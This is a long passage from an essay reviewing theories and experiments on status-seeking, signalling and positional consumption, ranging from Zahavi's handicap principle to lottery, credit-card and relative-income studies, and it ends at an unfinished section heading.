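A peacock's train makes it harder for him to survive. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the train attracts peahens because it is a burden. A male who can survive with it must be in good condition. If trains were no burden, weak males would grow them too, and peahens would stop responding to them. Zahavi later extended this idea, the handicap principle, by arguing that all honest signals have to be wasteful. It became popular after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he believed vindicated it. Anthropologists have since explained monuments, religious rituals and lavish generosity in much the same way.

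Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists should abandon the principle and that Grafen's model never supported it. In that model, a slightly longer train burdens a weak peacock more than a strong one, and each peacock grows the train that suits his condition, so no investment is wasted. Penn and Számadó also argue that the burden on an honest signaller is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

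Whether a signal is honest depends on what cheating would cost, or on how much less a cheat would gain than an honest signaller. In Spence's model of the job market, three units of education cost able applicants 3 and would cost the others 6, just enough to deter them. If education cost able applicants nothing but still cost the others 6, it would still deter the others, and employers could trust the signal even though nobody had paid for it. If it cost everyone 3, everyone would get it, and employers would learn nothing from it even though everyone had paid.

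Signals can survive without being fully honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated the evolution of a game in which one animal can ask another for help. When both handicap signalling and partly honest signalling were possible, handicap signalling seldom evolved, and partly honest signalling evolved far more often.

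So the expense of a cathedral or a watch does not show that it is a signal. Someone who thinks it is has to name the hidden quality it signals and explain why people without that quality would find the object harder to produce or less worth having.

### Hidden motives in everyday life

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue that in many areas of life people have more selfish motives than they claim, often a desire to show off, and hide these motives from themselves. When Hanson's colleague Tyler Cowen asked him how much of human behaviour comes down to signalling, Hanson answered, "In a rich society like ours, well over 90 percent" (Conversations with Tyler, *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, 2018).

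Hanson describes art as roughly whatever is impressive, hard to do and without much other purpose. He thinks students go to school largely to show what they are like, as Spence's applicants did, although they say they go to learn. Hanson and Simler observe that donors to charity seldom check what their money achieves. Anderson and colleagues cite studies that fit a signalling explanation, in which people gave more when they believed others could see them. Hanson also says that people press medical treatment on their relatives to show that they care, and that they don't much mind whether it works because neither the patient nor onlookers know which treatments do. He expects that they would choose more effective treatments if their audience knew more.

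The prediction about medicine is useful because it can be tested. The 90 percent figure is not a measurement, and it's hard to know what evidence would count against it. When Cowen suggested that introverts do the opposite of signalling, Hanson proposed that introverts are showing how little they hide. When asked which voluntary behaviour has the least to do with signalling, Hanson suggested scratching oneself.

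Many critics have told Hanson that people are simply following their feelings. He replies that people also eat because they are hungry, yet almost everyone accepts that they eat for nutrition. Economists rarely ask whether an explanation works through conscious intentions, and he sees no reason to treat signalling differently. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, answered on Econlib in November 2017 that hunger often is the real reason. He argued that many people will stuff themselves with tasty food they know is unhealthy, and that most people who have sex take steps to avoid having children.

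Caplan is right that a function need not be a motive, so the comparison with food supports only the claim that a taste evolved because it won status. To justify their subtitle, *Hidden Motives in Everyday Life*, Hanson and Simler need the stronger claim that status motivates people now. Hanson makes this stronger kind of claim about medicine when he predicts that people would behave differently in front of a different audience.

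Caplan also thinks that how wasteful signalling is depends on conscious feelings. Standard models assume that people dislike sending the signal, but if they enjoyed it, an apparent contest could be a game that everyone likes playing. Cowen had raised a similar point, and Hanson replied in part that young men might enjoy proving their strength in battle every day and still die at 25. In a comment on Caplan's post, David Friedman added that nobody can trust a signal that everyone enjoys sending, because a signal has to be harder to send when it is false. Love of an activity can create that difference. Someone who enjoys practising the violin will find it easier to become good than someone who hates it, so her playing can be a credible signal of devotion to music even if all she wants is to play.

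Cowen also objected that many visitors to the Minneapolis Institute of Art are elderly, and humans did not evolve in a world where 74-year-olds went to museums. He suggested that such behaviour may be an accidental by-product of traits that evolved for general purposes. Hanson replied that old people still need allies, and that evolution equipped us to notice general cues, such as whether something is expensive or difficult. Art fits those cues well. His reply explains how an old instinct could apply to a new object, but it doesn't show that the visitor is trying to impress anyone. Someone who responds to difficulty and skill might enjoy a painting just as much in an empty gallery, and whether the origin of that taste should count against it is a separate question.

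### How the drive might work in the mind

Hanson himself suggests in *Is Status-Seeking A Context-Neglecting-Value?* that the drive for status may not adjust to modern life, just as sexual desire still responds to pornography even though it leads to no children. Among our ancestors, a person who felt rich was probably richer than their neighbours. When a whole society gets rich, everyone may feel close to the top and behave accordingly, for instance by having fewer children and investing more in the standing of each, or by trying unusual things in the hope that others will follow.

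Hanson offers no data for this, and it fits poorly with two points in the review by Anderson and colleagues. First, people judge their own standing in a group about as accurately as their peers do. Second, Anderson and colleagues explain why countries have not become happier as they grew richer by the fact that neighbours' incomes rise too, so everyone's status stays the same. If Hanson were right, people should feel that their status had risen. Perhaps people judge their status well among colleagues and badly among millions of strangers, but that would need evidence.

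The forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* takes a more favourable view of how the drive for status has adapted. AI researchers call a system aligned if it reliably pursues the goal its designers intended. Some people cite contraception as proof that evolution failed to align humans with leaving descendants, but the post argues that it did much better with status. The marks of high status vary between cultures, yet people learn to recognise them, and some spend decades building careers that would have made no sense to their ancestors.

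Several readers objected that evolution was never aiming at status, so our interest in status does not count as a success for evolution. A footnote in the post adds that we may be choosing the target to fit the result. We count careers as status-seeking but overlook the hours people spend arguing with strangers online or playing the hero in a computer game. One reader complained that the idea can explain any behaviour after the fact: if a man sees his friends, he is winning status among them, and if he stays at work, he is after a promotion. Another replied that the idea still predicts he will do one of the relatively few things likely to raise his status.

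Steven Byrnes, who studies human social instincts to help make AI safe, doubts that the brain needs any concept of status. A boy may want to sit with the popular children and also dream of being a film star, without ever connecting the two. Both desires could arise just because he finds it rewarding to believe that people like him.

Byrnes calls this mechanism approval reward. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he describes it as the pleasure people feel when friends or people they admire seem to feel good about them, and the displeasure they feel when those people seem to feel bad about them. Imagining their reaction produces a weaker version of the same feeling. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how they look to others as often as 10,000 times a day, and he thinks they get pride from it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, also from 2025,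 he uses this to explain patience. Someone saving for a car is proud of the plan from the first day, so he gets an immediate reward even though he seems to be suffering now for a later benefit.

Byrnes accepts that people seek prestige, but he doesn't think it is the goal behind everything else that approval reward explains. If he brings a friend good news, her happiness is rewarding in itself, and her slightly better opinion of him is incidental. He also rejects the idea of a special instinct for self-deception as implausible neuroscience. He thinks that when people reflect on themselves, they tend to picture how they look to others, so they come to regard the desires that others admire as their own and the rest as lapses. A man whose friends praise the outdoors feels that he has failed to go for a walk when he stays in bed with a book. If his friends were bookish, he would instead feel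 that restlessness keeps him from reading. People can come to care about almost anything in this way, including, according to the writers Will Storr and Wei Dai, moral principles.

Byrnes's theory is still a hypothesis. He thinks the brain cells responsible are probably in the hypothalamus, but to his knowledge nobody has identified them. He also concedes that his theory and the prestige theory predict roughly the same behaviour.

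If he is right, secrecy is a weaker test of motive than it seemed. A collector who hides his egg from everyone may still enjoy imagining what a curator would think of it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes observes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't raise anyone's standing. He sets out his doubts as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, in which the pessimist objects that people start to behave erratically without real social contact. If imagined approval needs occasional support from real approval, a collector who relies on imagined approval alone should eventually lose interest, but it might take years to find out.

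In the same notes Byrnes mentions two ways a girl might come to take pride in an encyclopaedic knowledge of Disney princesses. One girl learns about them because the popular older children at school like them. Another loves the films, and her knowledge gradually becomes part of how she sees herself. Both have the same evolved drive and enjoy praise for what they know. We can't infer how much of either girl's interest depends on status from evidence that nearly everyone wants approval, or that high-status men had more children in 33 societies. To find out, someone would have to change who is watching, or what the other children like, and see whether her interest lasts.

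## Experiments on visibility, exclusivity and price

Experiments on visibility, exclusivity and price have used credit cards, T-shirts, art prints and political opinions. Researchers changed one thing, such as who could see a choice or who else could buy the same product, and tried to keep everything else the same. In several experiments people spent money they could have kept, whereas surveys on relative income usually ask people to choose between imaginary lives.

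### A credit card with and without its label

Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, worked with an Indonesian bank to separate a luxury's practical benefits from its label. The bank's platinum credit card is dark purple, with the word "Platinum" across the front. It comes with a higher credit limit, access to airport lounges and some discounts, and only a tenth of the bank's card customers qualified for it. For the experiment, the bank also offered all these benefits on a gold card that looked exactly like the one the customer already had.

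In September 2015 the bank phoned gold card customers and offered them either the platinum card or its benefits on a gold card, for about $26 a year. Callers told two groups that they had been picked at random, so that the offer wouldn't sound like a compliment. In these groups, 13.7 percent of the 271 customers offered the benefits on a gold card accepted, compared with 21 percent of the 281 offered the platinum card. Callers told another 283 customers that they were getting the platinum offer because they were among the bank's top customers, and 23 percent accepted, so the compliment made little difference.

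The bank later called back people who had turned down the gold version after hearing its price, and offered them 25 percent off. The researchers estimated that the discount would have raised acceptance by 3.7 percentage points, about half as much as the purple card did. They also estimated that the label was worth about $15.50 a year to the average customer, but they call this figure only suggestive.

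In a follow-up survey, only 1 percent of the customers who had refused the gold version said they did so because they doubted that the benefits were really the same, and none said the offer had offended them. But the callers had praised the platinum card as "elegantly designed" and said that everybody would notice the difference. Some customers may have responded to this sales talk or preferred the purple colour.

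In a second experiment, the bank told 93 platinum customers about a possible diamond card, which would cost slightly more and otherwise differ only in colour and design. It also told some of them, truthfully, that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card. Of the customers who heard this, 41 percent wanted the diamond card, compared with 22 percent of those who didn't. Both groups heard the same description of the card, so a liking for its design can't explain the difference. Pesendorfer's model of fashion predicts the same reaction when a design spreads to poorer buyers. With so few customers, though, a gap this large would appear about seven times in a hundred even if the news had no effect.

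The bank's records suggest that people also like to be seen with the card. Among 2,492 customers, those who had only just qualified for platinum made about 18 percent of their card payments in places such as restaurants and bars, compared with 11 percent for those with the highest gold limit. The two groups bought about equally often online, where nobody sees the card, and a survey found that platinum customers ate out no more than others. Almost half of the platinum customers had another card that would have given them cash back. The bank did not assign these cards at random, so people who care about status may have been more likely to get a platinum card.

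Bursztyn and colleagues also asked whether people want status goods less when they feel better about themselves. They asked 405 people online to write about either something that had made them proud or the last film they had seen. Everyone then chose between gift certificates for Armani and for Old Navy, a cheaper clothing chain. When both were worth $500, 30 percent of the film group chose Armani, compared with 22 percent of the pride group. An earlier trial with 167 of the bank's customers was too small to measure the effect of self-esteem precisely, but it also showed the main result, that customers were more willing to pay for the platinum card than for its benefits alone.

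If pride can replace a luxury, some people may want admiration because it helps them think well of themselves. But the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the label. The writing exercise raised scores on a self-esteem questionnaire by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Among people who had written about films, those with higher self-esteem were no less keen on Armani. Writing about a success may also have affected other things, such as self-control.

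### Hiding the score

Vesco (2017), in *Status Motivations*, studied what happened when Hacker News, a website where programmers and investors share articles, hid a mark of status. Readers there vote on each other's comments, and everyone could see how many points a comment had earned until the site began showing the score only to the comment's writer. Vesco followed 128 people who commented both before and after the change. Once the scores were private, those in the top 5 percent by status wrote about a third fewer helpful comments, while the others wrote about 28 percent more.

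Perhaps the leading members had been helpful partly because others could see their scores. These members could still see their own points but could no longer compare them with anyone else's, so they may have missed the admiration or the competition. But the sample is small, and something else may have changed on the site at the same time.

Vesco's other study was about the people who give status. Two members sometimes posted the same article, typically two or three weeks apart, and Vesco collected 8,595 such pairs. Readers could reward a post with an anonymous vote or with a comment under their username. Members with more than 500 points got about 60 percent more votes, and about 60 percent more comments, than members with fewer points. If readers had wanted to be seen associating with prominent members, status should have increased comments more than votes. Members with more than 10,000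 points, enough to be among the site's top hundred, had no significant advantage over those below that level.

Vesco found no evidence that readers had a taste for status, and concluded that they treated a member's standing as a sign that the article was worth reading. But comments are a poor measure of deference, because a commenter may disagree with the article. Votes also move a post to the front page, where more people can comment on it, so votes and comments might rise together whatever readers want. Even if Vesco is right about readers, members may still care a great deal about the points they collect.

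### Opinions as status symbols

Rob Henderson coined the term "luxury beliefs" in 2019 for opinions that give rich people status and do them little harm, while harming the poor. For example, a rich person who wants to defund the police can afford private security. The idea resembles Spence's model of education, with opinions in place of degrees.

In *Luxury beliefs*, Samahita (2024) tested this idea with twelve opinions that commentators had called luxury beliefs, on subjects such as open borders, drug use and standardised tests for university admission. Among 299 people, those who agreed with the opinions tended to have lower incomes, and were no better educated once Samahita allowed for other differences. When participants had to guess who would agree, they tended to picture someone still at college and earning less than $50,000 a year.

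Samahita then asked 534 people for their own opinions and told some of them that another participant would see their answers. Those with an audience agreed with the luxury beliefs no more often than those whose answers stayed private. This is unsurprising, because the earlier study had found that the opinions would do little for their status, and the audience was a near-anonymous stranger. Samahita suggests that the beliefs might still bring status in some places, such as elite universities. An experiment there would be a fairer test of whether people claim to hold them to impress others.

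### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, proposed that people value something more when others want it and can't have it. In their model, what a person would pay is

*v* + *α* × max(*w* − *v*, 0),

where *v* is how much she likes the thing itself, *w* is how much the keenest excluded person likes it, and *α* is how much she enjoys having what others are missing. Suppose Ann likes a print enough to pay $4 and her *α* is 0.5. If Bill would have paid $10 but isn't allowed to buy one, the print is worth 4 + 0.5 × 6 = $7 to her. If he would have paid only $3, shutting him out makes no difference.

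In the first experiment, 118 people in a university laboratory could buy a T-shirt designed for the study. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than that price bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by writing down a false amount. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people couldn't.

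Those who could still buy may have felt lucky, or assumed that the shirts were scarce. Imas and Madarász therefore ran auctions with another 274 people, with only one shirt in each. Excluding some bidders by the roll of a die raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though having fewer rivals should lower bids. This was a large increase, since the average bid in the whole experiment was $1.41. When the experimenter instead excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids were closer to those in an ordinary auction. The model predicts this, since nobody excluded wanted the shirt more than the winner did. But the difference between the two kinds of exclusion was statistically clear only in groups of six.

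Two further experiments, both anonymous and online, used a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In one, 446 people said what they would pay for the print if one, two or three others each had a 50 percent chance of being unable to buy it. Some knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. These people offered about $3.67 when one person might miss out and 68 cents more when three might. Offers stayed about the same among people who knew that the others wanted it no more than they did.

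In the other experiment, the median offer from 100 people rose from $4 to $6 when only 60 of them would get the chance to buy. If each print cost at least $2 to supply, a seller would have made more money by turning away 40 percent of the customers at random. About half of the participants offered more when others might miss out, a quarter offered the same, and 22 percent offered less.

The wish to impress an audience doesn't easily explain the online results, because nobody saw who bought a print, though a buyer could still tell guests the story. The motive is close to wanting rank for its own sake, which is claim (c), but Ann wants Bill to miss something he would have loved, rather than to be ahead of him.

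Some buyers may just have wanted a rare print. Excluding people who want the print reduces the number of copies on walls, but excluding people who don't care for it hardly changes that number. The auctions avoid this problem because there was only one shirt, but the people who had to sit out were in the same room. A wish to have what others are missing could explain the results of all four experiments, whereas each of the other explanations fits only some of them.

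Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints made with or without AI. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more. Imas thinks AI art never seems exclusive because people feel it could always be reproduced. But people may instead value a single human-made print as a link to the person who made it.

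### The history of an object

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *How Pleasure Works* (2010) that our enjoyment of a thing depends on what we believe it really is, including where it came from and who has touched it. This is a form of essentialism, the idea that things have a hidden nature that their appearance doesn't reveal. Bloom's view explains the preference for originals without relying on status.

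Bruce Hood and Bloom tested this with young children in *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates* (2008). They used a conjuring trick to convince the children that a machine could copy any object. Children who slept with a particular blanket or soft toy generally wanted the original back rather than the copy. Status seems unlikely to explain this preference, since the copy would look identical to the original.

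Adults have similar feelings about celebrities' belongings. In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (2011), George Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom found that sterilising clothing an admired celebrity had worn made people less keen to own it. Sterilising would not change how the clothing looked or what its owner could tell visitors.

People also seem to care who made a picture when looking at it on their own. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online quiz in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named their favourite. People thought a human had made their favourite 77 percent of the time, while others thought this of the same pictures only 55 percent of the time. The pattern was about as strong for favourites made by AI as for those made by human artists.

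Perhaps people enjoy a picture more if they believe a person made it, or perhaps they take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern among 230 people who rated poems before guessing who had written them, but we can't tell from either dataset which explanation is right. Of the people most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated favourite, often believing that a person had made it. Those who believed this were like the owner of Veblen's imitation silver spoon before he learns that it is an imitation.

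Other experiments suggest that many of them would like the picture less if they learned that AI had made it, since people usually lower their rating of a picture after hearing this. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that this bias persisted even when AI had only assisted a human artist. Bloom's view that people enjoy a connection with the maker fits these experiments at least as well as Veblen's view that they enjoy the expense, since none of the pictures in the quiz had a price.

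History and status are often hard to separate. When three of the Forbes eggs turned out not to have belonged to the czars, they lost some of both. To tell which mattered more, we would need an object whose history means a lot to its owner and nothing to anyone else, such as the child's blanket.

### Price and repeated exposure

Veblen's claim that people mistake expense for beauty has a close parallel in research on wine. In *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness* (2008), Hilke Plassmann and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people as they sipped wines, and told them a price for each. Some of the wines were served twice, with a different price each time. People said the same wine was more pleasant at the higher price, and a part of the brain associated with pleasure was more active.

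When people don't know the price, they don't seem to prefer expensive wine. Robin Goldstein and colleagues collected more than 6,000 blind tastings for *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008). On average, people enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less, though people with training in wine may have liked them a little more.

Someone lying in a scanner has nobody to impress, so the extra pleasure was probably sincere. But it may have had nothing to do with status, since people expect expensive wine to be good and that alone may make it taste better. A better experiment would give people a reason for the high price that is unrelated to quality, such as an import tax. If they still enjoyed the wine more, they would be responding to the expense itself.

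Familiarity can also affect taste. In 2003, the psychologist James Cutting found that students came to prefer Impressionist paintings he had shown them repeatedly in class. Perhaps people admire famous paintings largely because museums and books keep showing them. If so, a taste for great art could be little more than a habit learned from prestigious institutions.

Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013) with Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise. During lectures, they showed students paintings by Kinkade and by the respected Victorian artist John Everett Millais, some more often than others. The students liked Kinkade's paintings less the more often they saw them, but their liking for Millais's did not fall in the same way.

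So familiarity alone doesn't make people like a painting. Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing gave the students more chances to notice what was wrong with Kinkade's work, which would mean that taste partly tracks quality. The result fits John Stuart Mill's view that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both. But the study used only one despised painter and a small group of students. Kinkade's cottages also look much alike, so the students may just have got bored.

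### Romantic cues and showy spending

Some of the best-known experiments on showy spending have not held up. In *Blatant Benevolence and Conspicuous Consumption* (2007), Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues had men look at photographs of attractive women and imagine a date. Afterwards, these men said they would spend more on showy goods than other men did. Similar findings followed and seemed to support the idea that men buy luxuries to attract mates, as a peacock displays his train.

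In *Romance, Risk, and Replication* (2015), David Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce these effects in eight studies with more than 1,600 people in total, and none succeeded. They also found strong signs in the existing literature that researchers had published only their successes or had tried different analyses until one worked.

These experiments no longer support the idea that a taste for luxury evolved because it attracted mates, though it could still have done so if the taste is constant rather than triggered by a photograph. The failure is also a reason for caution about the self-esteem experiment, which used a similarly brief prompt (writing a paragraph about one's pride) and found an effect not much larger than chance might produce.

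### Which claims the designs can separate

The designs differ in which of the four claims they can distinguish: (a) the taste evolved because it brought status, (b) the person is motivated by status now, (c) the person wants rank itself, or (d) the person acquired the taste because of status but now has it independently of status.

| What the researcher changes | What the result can separate | What it leaves open |
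|---|---|---|
| The label, with the same benefits | Wanting the label from wanting the benefits | Any of the four claims could explain a wish for the label |
| Who else can have the same thing | (b) and (c) from (d) | Whether the person wants admiration or rank |
| Whether others can see a choice | (b) from (c) and (d) | Whether an imagined audience is enough |
| Whether people can see each other's scores | (b) and (c) from (d) | Whether the person misses the audience or the comparison |
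| Who is shut out, with no audience | (c) from (b) and (d) | Whether the person wants superiority or just a rare object |
| The price people see | None of the four | Whether people respond to expense or to expected quality |
| How often people see a painting | A taste that responds to the work from mere familiarity | How the taste began |

None of these experiments tests (a), because an evolved taste could produce almost any of the results, and none compares people with different upbringings.

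To test (d), researchers would have to follow people for years after they took up a pursuit to impress others, and then remove the status it gave them. The diamond card experiment comes closest, since customers were told that their platinum cards had become less exclusive. But few people are likely to grow fond of a credit card for its own sake, so we can learn little from the experiment about someone who has played the violin for twenty years.

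## Evidence from spending, surveys and reported happiness

Researchers can rarely change people's incomes, let alone the incomes of everyone around them. So to find out how much people care about being richer than others, researchers have mostly asked people to choose between imaginary lives, studied what households buy, and compared how happy people say they are when those around them are richer or poorer.

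### Choosing between two incomes

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, staff and faculty at the Harvard School of Public Health which of two worlds with the same prices they would prefer.

- A: the respondent makes $50,000 a year, twice as much as other people, who make $25,000.
- B: the respondent makes $100,000 a year, half as much as other people, who make $200,000.

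About half chose A, where they could buy half as much but would be ahead.

We can work out how much someone has to care about other people's incomes to choose A. Suppose her satisfaction is

log *y* − *γ* log *x*,

where *y* is her own income, *x* is what others earn, and *γ* is the share of a raise's value that disappears if everyone else gets the same raise. If *γ* is 0, she doesn't care what others earn, and if it is 1, she cares only about the ratio. Moving from A to B doubles her own income, which adds log 2. It also multiplies other people's income by eight, which costs her *γ* log 8, or 3*γ* log 2. She therefore prefers A if *γ* is more than a third.

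By this formula, multiplying every amount by four should not change people's choices. But in one set of answers from Solnick and Hemenway's surveys, 33 percent chose A at the amounts above, and 48 percent chose it when A meant earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000, and B meant earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000. Perhaps people care more about rank once they expect to be comfortable either way.

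The Harvard respondents cared most about their rank in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their rank in vacation time. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes later surveys with similar results. In a random sample of Swedes, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that people cared a great deal about their rank in income and cars, but not in leisure or car safety. Alpizar and colleagues found that students in Costa Rica cared more about their rank in houses and cars than in vacations and insurance, though they cared considerably about those too. These results support Frank's argument that people work too much to buy positional goods, as long as people care sufficiently more about their rank in houses than in vacations.

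The reason people choose A is less clear. The question rules out higher prices, but someone who earns half as much as everyone else may still expect to lose out on houses near good schools. She may also suspect that her employer is cheating her, and resent the unfairness more than the rank. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, a critique of these surveys, argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the questions and on what respondents know, and that in practice people choose real income over relative income.

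Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to separate the wish to be richer than others from the wish to look richer. Their choices varied not only one's own income and other people's, but also what others believe one earns. In their example, others earn $200,000 on average. A person can earn $100,000 and have everyone know it, or earn $90,000 and have everyone believe it is $120,000. Anyone who picks the second option gives up $10,000 to look richer.

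The researchers worried that people would be embarrassed to admit this, so in their preferred experiment they asked Americans to predict what most others would choose, and paid them for correct predictions. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.26 percent of their income to look 1 percent richer, and 0.16 percent to make others 1 percent poorer. Bottan and colleagues estimated that being richer than others without anyone knowing is worth at most 19 percent as much as looking richer. This favours claim (b), that people want admiration, over claim (c), that they want rank itself.

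However, Bottan and colleagues estimated that 41 percent of people would rather have richer peers, perhaps because a richer society has better public services. If so, these benefits could hide a wish to be richer than others. When the researchers asked people directly what they would choose, the average answer changed to a preference for looking poorer. Bottan and colleagues attribute this to embarrassment, but the predictions may be biased too. They cite earlier research in which people thought others cared more about status than they did themselves. For grades, the answers implied a wish to look cleverer and a preference for classmates with good grades, whether or not the researchers paid for predictions.

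### Spending that others can see

If people spend to impress others, they should spend much of any extra money on things that others notice. To test this, Ori Heffetz asked 480 Americans by telephone in 2004 how quickly they would notice that a new acquaintance spent more than average on each of 31 kinds of goods and services. Cars, tobacco, clothes and jewellery ranked near the top, while underwear, life insurance and home insurance ranked last.

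Heffetz compared these answers with each category's income elasticity, which is roughly the percentage increase in a household's spending on the category when its budget grows by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, the category takes a larger share of the budget as people get richer. In *A test of conspicuous consumption*, he found that more visible categories tended to have higher elasticities. Visibility could predict 18 percent of the variation in elasticity between categories for the population as a whole, and up to a third among richer households.

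*Expenditure Visibility and Consumer Behavior* (Heffetz, 2018) repeated the survey ten years later and found almost exactly the same ranking, although smartphones and social media had since arrived. Heffetz also asked other people how quickly they would notice someone spending *less* than average, and what impression each kind of spending would make. Together the four measures explained 73 percent of the variation, compared with 17 percent for the original one, though four measures can fit 31 categories more easily than one can.

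Answers to the new questions showed that people notice low spending on jewellery about as readily as low spending on groceries, but they notice high spending on jewellery much more readily. Heffetz suggests that people who have spent a lot on a necklace or a trip draw attention to it, for example by mentioning the designer or sharing photographs.

There are explanations other than signalling. The categories that people notice fastest tend to make a worse impression when someone spends a lot on them, which is odd if people buy them to be admired. People may notice spending on jewellery because the rich buy so much more of it than everyone else, in which case high elasticity makes a good visible, not the reverse. Heffetz leaves open which way the causation runs. People can also learn whether a car is worth buying from seeing a neighbour's, which they can't do with life insurance.

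*Conspicuous Consumption and Race*, by Charles, Hurst and Roussanov, found that Black and Hispanic Americans spent a larger share of their budgets on clothing, jewellery and cars than White Americans in similar circumstances. The researchers attributed this to signalling rather than different tastes. They reasoned that strangers guess a person's income partly from the person's group, so someone from a poorer group has more to gain by showing that they have money. If so, people of any race should spend less on visible goods where their own group is richer.

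The researchers found this pattern within each group, including Whites, when they compared states. Differences in group income explained most of the gap between the races. A taste particular to one group would not produce this pattern. Simple imitation wouldn't either, because people with richer peers would see more jewellery and buy more of it. But people may want to look well off for reasons other than admiration. For example, a Black customer may dress well so that shop assistants don't treat him as a thief.

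Comparisons between states can mislead because states differ in many ways. The Dutch Postcode Lottery comes closer to an experiment. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the lottery picks a postcode at random each week and gives cash and a new BMW to everyone there who bought a ticket. A postcode covers about 19 households, and in a typical winning one, about a third receive prizes worth some eight months' income while the rest get nothing.

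*The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008) found that neighbours' lottery winnings affected two kinds of spending: cars and exterior home renovations. A later version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), reported that non-players who lived next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than other non-players. Most people who won a BMW sold it.

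The lottery picks postcodes at random, so local prices and the kind of people who live there can't easily explain the difference. Recommendations don't explain it well either, since a winner could recommend a kitchen fitter as readily as a house painter. Imitation is harder to rule out, because people can copy only what they see. The researchers found no sign that neighbours' winnings made people less happy six months later. But the winners were no happier either, so the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect either effect.

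The Dutch neighbours spent more on visible goods when the people around them got richer, whereas Charles and his colleagues found that people with richer peers spend less on them. The difference may depend on who sees the goods. Strangers have to guess a person's income from his clothes and his group, but his neighbours already know roughly how well off he is, and their new car makes his own look old.

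### Richer neighbours and less happiness

Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, asked whether people feel worse off when those around them earn more. He combined a survey of about 10,000 Americans, interviewed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, with data on earnings in their local areas, which had about 150,000 inhabitants each. People rated their happiness from 1 to 7. In the simplest comparison, an increase in a person's own income raised reported happiness by as much as an equal percentage increase in the area's income lowered it.

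Luttmer then checked other explanations.

- **Local prices.** Money buys less in an expensive area. Luttmer therefore dropped people's actual incomes and house values, and compared people with the same kind of job and education, who should be able to afford much the same things wherever they live. The effect of richer neighbours shrank but remained.
- **Housing and schools.** If higher house prices were to blame, renters should suffer more than owners, and if schools were, parents should suffer more than people without children. He found neither.
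- **Unhappy people moving to rich areas.** When he followed the same people over time, the estimate was similar but less certain. When he also left out everyone who had moved, it became too imprecise to be useful.
- **A different idea of happiness.** People among the rich might set a higher standard for calling themselves happy without feeling any worse. But those with richer neighbours also worried more about paying their bills and quarrelled more with their partners about money, and these answers depend less on what "happy" means.

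The evidence also suggests how the harm arises. The effect of richer neighbours was larger for people who often socialised with their neighbours, but no larger for those who saw more of friends elsewhere. Richer neighbours mainly reduced satisfaction with home, finances and leisure, rather than with family life or health. People also seemed to mind the earnings of similarly educated neighbours more than those of other neighbours, though this result is weak. Luttmer found no effect on self-reported health and little on depression. His tests make local prices an unlikely explanation, but they cannot separate envy from a sense of unfairness, or from new wants picked up by visiting bigger houses.

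In autumn 2001, Norwegian newspapers put the country's tax records online. The records had long been public but were awkward to consult, and now anyone could look up a neighbour's income in seconds. This changed what people knew about incomes without changing the incomes themselves. Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied the effect in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), using surveys from 1985 to 2013. After the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. The increase was larger among people with better internet access.

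This is some of the best evidence that comparison itself affects happiness, because the website didn't raise rents or close schools. But it showed people's rank to their neighbours as well as to themselves, so the evidence can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of admiration. The website may also have convinced poorer Norwegians that others were paid too much.

Studies of workplaces suggest that fairness matters. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told some University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the typical colleague became less satisfied with their jobs, but those who earned more did not become more satisfied. If people simply enjoyed rank, the better paid should have become more satisfied. They may have thought they deserved their pay, or they may have already guessed their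 position.

Higher earnings among other people can even make someone work harder or feel more satisfied. Zoë Cullen and Perez-Truglia found in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (2022) that employees of a large company worked less when they learned that their peers earned more than they had thought, but worked harder when they learned this about their managers. They may have seen a manager's pay as a salary they could one day earn. Claudia Senik found something similar in Russia in the 1990s, where people were more satisfied when others like them earned more. The economy was changing so fast that people may have seen a colleague's raise more as a sign of their own prospects than of their rank.

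### How much of a raise is relative

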